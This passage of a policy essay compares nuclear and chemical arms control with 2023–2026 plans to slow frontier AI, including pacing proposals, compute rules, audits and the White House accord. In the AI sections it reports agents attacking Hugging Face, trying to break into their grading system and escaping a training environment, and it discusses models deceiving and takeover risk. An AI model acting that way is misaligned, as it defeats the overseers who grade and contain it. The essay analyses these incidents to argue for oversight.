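| Schedule 1 | Sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no commercial use | No more than one tonne per country, for research, medical or protective purposes |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Larger users and producers declare their plants and accept inspection |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Large producers declare their plants and accept inspection |
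| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Large plants declare themselves, since some could switch to weapons, and may receive inspectors |

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Companies tolerate them because the treaty protects commercial secrets and leaves most of their business alone.

Inspectors under the Convention can treat quantity as evidence of intent, because a paint factory has no reason to own ten tonnes of sarin. They could not infer intent from a single copy of an AI model, which can be equally useful to a programmer or an attacker.

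The treaty's lists of chemicals also become outdated. Novichok agents were not listed when the Skripals fell ill, although using them as weapons was already illegal. Members added the agents in 2019, in the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect, according to OPCW (2022).

Any member with suspicions that routine visits cannot resolve may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, at short notice. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, even over Syria. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing embarrasses itself and gives the accused country a clean result to show.

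## North Korea and Iran: freezing a nuclear programme or rolling it back

The United States reached nuclear agreements with North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015, when each country was close to being able to build a bomb. North Korea agreed to stop producing plutonium but kept its plants and its used reactor fuel. Iran agreed to remove most of its equipment for enriching uranium and nearly all the uranium it had enriched. Both agreements later collapsed, so we can compare how quickly each programme recovered.

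### The freeze at Yongbyon

Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically. North Korea had a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and was building two much larger reactors. In the spring of 1994, it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor. The rods held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site before it chose to negotiate.

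The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors, seal the reprocessing plant and store the fuel rods without extracting their plutonium, according to NTI's summary. In return, an international consortium would build it two light-water reactors, whose byproducts are harder to use in weapons, as Congressional Digest's *U.S.-North Korea Agreed Framework* (2003) explains. Until the reactors were ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, according to the Peace Agreements Database's text of the *Agreed Framework*.

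Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea would first freeze its nuclear programme, then accept inspections to account for all its nuclear material, and only then dismantle its plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. IAEA inspectors had found signs in 1992 that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it declared, but the agreement made them wait years for the right to find out how much.

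The freeze itself was easy to check. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, put seals and cameras on the equipment, and watched American technicians pack the fuel rods into canisters. Satellites could also detect the heat and steam from a running reactor.

### Enrichment and the restart

The Agreed Framework froze specific plutonium plants. It also referred to a 1992 declaration in which North and South Korea had promised not to own enrichment plants, but it gave inspectors no way to check that promise. In the late 1990s North Korea obtained centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a Pakistani network. American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and reported that it had admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea denied making this admission.

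The consortium then suspended the oil deliveries. North Korea also had a complaint, since the first light-water reactor was due in 2003 and builders had only just begun pouring the concrete. In December 2002 it removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by the end of February, about two months after removing the seals, it was running the small reactor again. Later that year it said it had extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 rods. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon.

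### A bargaining chip or a useful pause?

Critics of the Agreed Framework argue that North Korea sold the same concession repeatedly. Because the reactor and the rods stayed in place, it could restart quickly, which made its threats to do so credible whenever it wanted more oil or felt cheated. Meanwhile, it could work on enrichment in secret. On this view, the United States paid for a freeze for eight years and got no lasting limit on the programme.

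Defenders of the freeze point to the plutonium that North Korea did not make in those eight years. The small reactor could produce roughly one bomb's worth a year. By American estimates, the two larger ones could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year. They deteriorated so badly while construction was stopped that North Korea never finished them. For those two reactors, the freeze became something close to a rollback, although no clause required it. Defenders also doubt that North Korea would have accepted immediate dismantling in 1994, when it had no reason to trust that the new reactors would arrive.

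The defenders have the better argument about plutonium, though the critics are right that the freeze left North Korea in a strong position. In 2003 the spent fuel rods were a greater danger than the restarted reactor, because they already held enough plutonium for several bombs, while the reactor needed about a year to make enough for one. If the United States had insisted on shipping the rods abroad at the start, North Korea could have restarted the reactor and still been much further from a bomb. That is presumably why it kept them.

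### What Iran gave up

Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz and at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. In July 2015 it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return, the six countries lifted nuclear-related sanctions. The figures below come mainly from *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration of the limit |
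|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,500 | 6,104, all first-generation | 10 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 9,900 | 5,060 | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment level | Nearly 20 percent, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Uranium enrichment at Fordow | Yes | None | 15 years |

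Inspectors confirmed that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and disposed of 98 percent of its enriched uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Iran also closed off the plutonium route. It was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. The deal, in EEAS's *Annex 1*, required Iran to remove the reactor's core vessel and fill the vessel's openings with concrete so that nobody could use it again. The redesigned reactor would have made less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, and Iran promised to send the used fuel abroad and not to reprocess any for 15 years.

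The surplus centrifuges went into storage under IAEA monitoring. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, wanted Iran to destroy them so that it couldn't reinstall them and rush to a bomb. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* argues that destroying them would have been worse, because Iran would then have demanded factories to make spare machines, and lawful production would have made unlawful production harder to detect. Reinstalling the stored machines would also have been slow and conspicuous. In its fastest two years, Iran had installed about 11,000 centrifuges, fewer than it was storing.

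### Working out the breakout time

Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to extend Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade. They decided how much time other governments would need to respond, then worked out what limits on Iran's programme would provide that time. Some people now propose the same method for AI.

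Breakout time here means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, about 27 kilograms at 90 percent uranium-235. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. The basic calculation is:

breakout time in years = W / (N × s)

W is the enrichment work remaining, N is the number of centrifuges, and s is the work each centrifuge does in a year. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, gives the main inputs in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran's first-generation centrifuges each did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year.

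Starting with slightly enriched uranium greatly reduces W, the separative work needed to make a bomb. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 26 at 3.67 percent enrichment and four at 20 percent, so most of the unwanted atoms are gone long before the uranium reaches bomb grade. With the usual assumption that the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, a bomb requires about 1,900 more SWU starting from 3.67 percent uranium, and about 500 starting from 20 percent uranium.

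The 300 kilograms that Iran could keep would have given it only a small head start. The limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, and 300 kilograms of the gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. A bomb needs about 720 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent, so the permitted stock would supply 28 percent of it. The rest would have to start as natural uranium:

W = 0.28 × 1,900 + 0.72 × 5,000 ≈ 4,100 SWU

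The table combines these figures, with each centrifuge doing 1 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Centrifuges | Work left, SWU | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of 3.67 percent uranium | 9,000 | 1,900 | 2.5 months |
| Plenty of 3.67 percent uranium | 5,060 | 1,900 | 4.5 months |
| Natural uranium only | 9,000 | 5,000 | 6.7 months |
| 300 kg at 3.67 percent, then natural uranium | 5,060 | 4,100 | 9.7 months |
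| One bomb's worth at 20 percent | 5,060 | 500 | 1.2 months |

Cutting only the centrifuges would have left a breakout time of less than five months, and eliminating only the stock would have left less than seven. The negotiators also needed to limit the enrichment level. With one bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium, Iran could have kept to 5,060 centrifuges and still had a breakout time of about five weeks (last row).

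The calculation gives a little under ten months for the deal rather than a year. It would give just over twelve months if each centrifuge did only 0.8 SWU a year. The official estimate was based on the machines' observed performance and on Iran not having arranged them to make bomb material. Heinonen calculated a shorter time, seven to eight months, for a rumoured version of the deal with 6,500 centrifuges and 500 kilograms of gas, and he asked what figures Washington had used.

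The precision of these estimates is also somewhat misleading. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) calls breakout time a "seemingly tangible metric" that the administration would use to win over Congress. Breakout time leaves out the time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon, which Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts at between a month and a year. It also assumes that Iran would use the plants inspectors were watching, although American intelligence agencies thought Iran more likely to use secret ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*.

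How much of that year governments would have to respond depends on how quickly inspectors notice a violation. Heinonen expected them to detect an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran tried to hide it, inspectors could need three months to collect and analyse environmental samples before any government was sure enough to act.

### Inspections and expiry dates

Inspectors had continuous access to Natanz and Fordow and could ask to visit undeclared sites. If Iran objected, a dispute procedure could delay them for up to 24 days. Critics thought this was long enough to clean up a small workshop, although traces of uranium are hard to remove completely. The deal also let the IAEA monitor the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore for 25. These measures partly addressed the completeness problem, since a secret enrichment plant would have needed secret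 supplies of centrifuge parts and ore.

The limits were set to expire in stages. After eight and a half years, Iran could test its most advanced centrifuges, the IR-6 and IR-8, in groups of 30. After ten, it could begin replacing its old machines, and the UN Security Council's provisions would also end under its *Resolution 2231*. After fifteen, every limit on the level, amount and location of enrichment would end. President Barack Obama acknowledged in an interview quoted by Michigan Public (2015) that by years 13 to 15 breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". Some contributors to *Uranium* expected a breakout time of two to three months at year 15, while others expected a few weeks.

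Opponents called the expiry of the deal's limits a delayed permission to build bombs. Supporters answered that without a deal Iran could reach the same position much sooner. Iran would also remain bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the limits expired, so building a bomb would still be illegal. Both arguments are sound, and the underlying disagreement was about what Iran's government would want in 2030.

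### After the American withdrawal

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying with its limits. Iran kept to the limits for another year. In January 2019 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still estimated Iran's breakout time at about twelve months.

In May 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in steps, telling the IAEA in advance. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) takes this openness as evidence that Iran was pressing for sanctions relief rather than rushing to a bomb. Like North Korea, Iran was using a reversible step as leverage. By late February 2020 its breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates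 and Enriched Uranium Stocks*. The deal had added nine or ten months to the breakout time, and more than four-fifths of that gain had been lost since May 2019.

Iran's nuclear programme then advanced well beyond where it had been before the deal. In February 2021 inspectors lost the ability to monitor its manufacture of centrifuges, and that April Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms at that level. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculates that 99 percent of the work needed to bring this stock to weapons grade was already done. Finishing the whole stock, enough for nine bombs, would take only 564 more separative work units (SWU), or about 63 per bomb. One group of 175 IR-6 centrifuges does 912 SWU a year, so it could enrich enough uranium for one bomb every 25 days.

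Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to an estimate in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That was many more than the 2015 nuclear deal had removed, but the deal had also let inspectors track the uranium. The inspectors left after the strikes, and a new Iranian law allowed the government to keep them out, as the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* explains. Britain, France and Germany then used a clause in the 2015 arrangements to bring back UN sanctions, which took effect on 28 September 2025.

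A second war began on 28 February 2026, and strikes hit more nuclear sites. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for a sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The memorandum left the rest of the nuclear programme to two months of talks, as Arab News reported in *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026).

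Those talks had not produced a settlement by November, when *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described renewed diplomacy. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) that Qatar and Pakistan had proposed capping uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, the same limit as in 2015. It cited unnamed Al Arabiya sources, and nobody has confirmed the report. Iran insists that its enriched uranium will not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

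Inspectors still do not know where that uranium is. In the quarter before the IAEA board met on 19 November 2026, they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 bombing began, but inspectors have never seen it and do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

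Holdren wrote in May 2026 that it was impossible to say how long Iran would now need. He calculated that a quarter of its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium and 1 percent of its old centrifuges would be enough to make the uranium for three bombs in four and a half months.

### Does a rollback buy more than time?

Nuclear knowledge, like knowledge of chemical weapons, survives when the equipment is gone. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran already had the technical ability to make a bomb but had not decided to make one. A sceptic would conclude that the 2015 deal could only delay Iran, and that the delay was bound to shrink as Iran's centrifuges improved.

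The arithmetic partly supports this. An IR-6 does about 5.2 SWU a year, by Goldston's figures. If Iran had 5,060 of them and 300 kilograms of low-enriched gas, its breakout time would be under two months instead of almost ten. In *Coming Up Short*, the blogger strategicsimplicity estimates that even a deal that removed all of Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium would now leave a breakout time of only six or seven months. This estimate assumes Iran has replacement centrifuges on hand, which inspectors cannot rule out after more than five years without access to its workshops.

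On the other side of the argument, a year's warning was useful because it let governments respond with sanctions or negotiations before they had to consider war. Inspections under the rollback also produced a detailed record of Iran's uranium and machines, which made a secret programme harder to start. South Africa's engineers also kept their knowledge, but its governments have not rebuilt the bombs because they have not wanted them. Even if a rollback cannot change a country's aims, it can last long enough for them to change for other reasons.

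Iran's aims had little chance to change, because the United States withdrew less than two and a half years after the limits took effect. The deal's collapse therefore suggests that a rollback, like North Korea's freeze, depends on the other side continuing to provide the benefits it promised. It is poor evidence that a rollback must fail when knowledge survives. Iran's lasting gain was in centrifuge design, so a new agreement that copied the 2015 numerical limits without restricting the type of centrifuge would leave Iran much closer to a bomb than the original did.

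## Company and government plans to slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Most current plans for limiting AI resemble North Korea's freeze more than Iran's rollback. Under these plans, companies would pause or slow the training of stronger models but keep selling access to the models they already have. Proposals to delete existing models are much rarer.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI companies in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 the week before, and the institute did not ask the company to withdraw it. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

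In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense at the time. Developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months, he says, because their models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Present models can do both, and he believes that a year or two of extra research on them could greatly reduce the risk from later ones. His point about laboratory research is fair, but the pause was also meant to give governments time to write rules and set up regulators, which they could have done without a more capable model to study.

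According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a second letter in July 2026. They were worried about AI models doing more and more of the work of building their successors. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

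### What Amodei proposes

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI research had become much faster since the summer because AI was doing more of it. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet.

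The September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with the same access as employees. It also proposed that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and then seek an understanding with China. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Musk replied that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the company was considering slowing down, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

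On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI industry, describes in more detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine frontier models and could block a release or even a training run.
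3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The agency would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept up.

In September Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that the second and fifth elements together come close to a licence to train. That would be a powerful cap, but nobody has yet said where the thresholds would lie or which tests would measure them, and those choices would determine how much the law slowed anyone.

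### What Anthropic has already done

Anthropic immediately adopted a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety and security researchers can use the model from the first day, so someone must decide which research counts as safety, and much safety research also makes models more useful.

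By a rough calculation, a 14-day wait would delay each new Anthropic model by less than a week. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If Anthropic's researchers had no AI help during the wait and worked at half speed, they would do seven days' work in 14, and each new model would arrive a week later. A 90-day wait would delay each model by 45 days. The actual delays would be shorter, since the researchers could go on using the previous model.

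Anthropic's other delays probably matter more. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve its alignment work. Another instalment of Parekh's newsletter, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), lists the company's other measures. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It calls these measures experiments and has not promised to continue them.

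OpenAI has held models back too. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. That month it also delayed the launch of Astra to strengthen the model's safeguards, and then shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had fallen short in alignment tests. A later version came out in November. The delays at both companies all affected models that customers did not yet have.

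Such promises are hard for outsiders to check, because a training run that has not started leaves nothing to see, and a company could use a new model for forbidden research without any customer noticing. Evaluators inside the company could look at its computer logs and talk to its staff, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification. Anthropic has begun working with some. They can report a broken promise but not punish it, and a company that volunteered to let evaluators in can also ask them to leave, as North Korea did with its inspectors in 2002.

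### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

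To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts text. The standard formula is:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

N is the number of words or word fragments in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th one when predicting it. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

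Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number that auditors can compute quickly and that falls smoothly as models improve. But it can miss progress made after pretraining, when developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and complete long tasks. This training can make the model far more useful, and more dangerous, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could also lower the score by training on the test text, or deliberately raise it to stay within a capability limit. Auditors would need secret test texts and access to the model as it was right after pretraining.

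Constantin notes that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the plan is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI has at least published its own perplexity scores and named a test for the first threshold. But without a specific limit or anyone to check it, the plan is closer to a proposal for negotiations than to a cap.

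### Making all the chips serve customers

The most detailed plans come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. It proposes four rules that the US government could impose on American companies.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use their compute only for inference, or running finished models, for customers. Chips that customers didn't need would stand idle. The companies would still earn money from their existing models but would have no compute of their own for frontier training. Their engineers could still find ways to run the models more cheaply, and a company that expected the rule could prepare training data in advance.

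A rule that lets companies use their chips only to serve customers caps capability but increases deployment, because companies will probably cut prices to attract more customers. In Gan's economic model, the step hazard falls to nearly zero, while the state hazard may rise because more people would be using the same models for more purposes.

The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap, and its second rule would let training resume within limits. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. It would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with a few exceptions. Auditors would then have less need to judge whether an experiment was really about safety, because a company that used its safety compute to improve its models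 would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. But full publication would discourage companies from running safety experiments on their best secret methods, so the project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and adjust the details before raising it.

The project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. If a company had been spending half its compute on research, the rule would cut its effective research effort from 50 percent to 10 percent. But the limit would weaken as companies bought more chips. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, 10 percent of the company's compute would match the original 50 percent after about 14 months. The government would have to keep lowering the permitted shares, and the project suggests measuring capabilities regularly to determine when.

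To check the shares, auditors would need as much access to a company's systems as a senior employee has. They would confirm that work claimed for customers really was for them, since a company could pay a friendly outside firm to generate training data and then buy the data back. The project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use. It thinks interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough. A foreign government would want much stronger evidence, perhaps from devices attached to the data centre's network.

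The third rule is an alternative to the second. Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This resembles Anthropic's 14-day wait but is almost twenty times as long, and the project is less sure than Amodei that safety work should be exempt. The public would usually have a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The rule would also have the most effect if AI turned out to be very good at improving itself, which is when a delay would be most valuable. Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research.

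The fourth rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to stay below a maximum. In the project's example, three companies may each run a risk of about 1 percent a month. Over 17 months the total comes to:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 0.40, or 40 percent

The project admits that this is an enormous risk to accept, but in the same example an uncontrolled race has a 75 percent chance of ending in takeover. The monthly limit also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the slowdown stretched that period to 30 months, each company's limit would have to be about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total risk the same. No assessor today could reliably tell a monthly risk of 0.6 percent from one of 1 percent, and the METR risk report that the project cites as a precedent contains no numerical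 estimates. Still, only this one of the four rules could lead to something like a rollback, because a company that caught a model sabotaging its work might have to take the model out of use to get back under the limit.

### What governments have done

The American government has chosen to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord doesn't limit capability or compute and creates no new legal duties,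 though it leaves open the possibility of later laws.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord does not itself slow AI development, but it could help with a later cap, since auditors already familiar with a company could check a limit sooner.

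The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit in September, a step Amodei welcomes in a footnote. A hotline could keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not restrict which AI systems either country trains.

Some American states have binding rules. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how capable a model may be. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would set such a limit if it passed. It targets machines far more capable than people, so it too is a limit on future systems. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI law for 2027, but any bill still needs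 Trump's signature.

| Measure | Effect on new models | Who would check | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Delays their use in building successors | Evaluators inside the company | Voluntary |
| Amodei's outline for a law | An agency could block training or release | The agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | None |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Safeguards required at each threshold | Nobody named | None |
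| All compute to customers | No frontier training | Auditors inside the company | None |
| White House accord | No limit | Internal teams, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | No limit, but developers must disclose their safety plans | State officials | Binding in California |
| Sanders bill | Bans superintelligence | Would depend on the final law | None |

Polls suggest that Americans would accept slower AI development. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible progress. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, found that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe. Both surveys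 predate the incidents and company warnings of 2026. They also covered only future progress, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to losing a model they use every day. It is also uncertain, as it was with the nuclear freeze polls of 1983, whether support would last if people learned that a rival was pulling ahead.

### Would China gain?

Critics of a slowdown most often object that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to close it if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that American researchers discovered, so Chinese companies would slow down too. The project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their weights from theft by a determined state. Racing ahead might give China a stronger model to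 steal, while a slower pace would leave time to improve security. If China came close anyway, the United States could speed up again.

Amodei proposes keeping chips from China while American companies slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and supports three bills on the subject that Amodei wants passed.

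These replies justify a delay of several months better than a long one. Even on the project's estimate, the United States could halt alone for about a year before losing its lead. Chinese companies can also keep distilling existing models as long as those stay on sale, so they could catch up more easily if the United States only stopped advancing than if it also withdrew its most capable models. A longer slowdown would need China's consent. China would probably want the export controls lifted in return, so Amodei's plan to seek China's cooperation while tightening the controls may be hard to carry out.

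### Would the leading companies gain?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. A slowdown could protect its lead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He doubts that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can ever align, and observes that the concerns were not strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing in November.

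Both pieces came out in September, and Amodei's November outline meets part of the criticism by giving a government agency the power to stop a training run. The law it proposes wouldapply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small competitor would not need a safety department before it could start. But a rival a few months behind would come under the law just as it was about to catch up, and it might have fewer people to spare for proving that its models were safe. Karpf may be right to suspect Amodei's motives, but that is a reason to have officials set the thresholds rather than to have none.

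### Are the plans too weak, or too ambitious?

Mowshowitz thinks that what Anthropic regards as a high safety standard is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company speeds up the whole field by staying at the front of it. The gap between the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days it recommends for everyone supports this view. Amodei responds that the wait may get longer, that other companies tend to copy good practices, and that even six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right about six weeks, but 14 days is only a third of that, and too short. Anthropic alone cannot delay every new model long enough to matter without falling too far behind its competitors, which is the main argument for a law.

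Others consider any such law unworkable. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, although his September essay was praised. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he values AI's benefits.

A short pause in one country seems feasible. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training in September, and Anthropic postponed a major run by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could order all its companies to pace themselves today with little preparation. No company can make its competitors stop on its own, and an agreement among them to hold back products might break competition law, so Amodei expects to need the government's help. A pause could be feasible without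 being desirable, and the project's members disagree about whether aggressive limits should start now or wait until AI can write software without people.

### Why companies prefer a cap

Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from existing models. Delaying the next model postpones both its income and its training cost, while withdrawing a current one would cut off income and break promises to customers. The AI Futures Project designed its compute rules so that companies could keep earning. Investors did not seem alarmed when Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

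A shared cap would also free a company from the fear that competitors will overtake it while it holds back. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" and argues for common rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. A general withdrawal would also treat competitors equally, but each would lose its best product.

The navies of 1922 also gave up their next generation of ships, but they had already spent a great deal on them. AI companies have so far agreed mostly to postpone models they have not yet trained, and to thresholds that nobody has set. Their support will be tested harder when an agency blocks a model that is already finished and paid for, because to its developer that would feel much like having to withdraw a model already in use.

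## A draft treaty capping AI training compute

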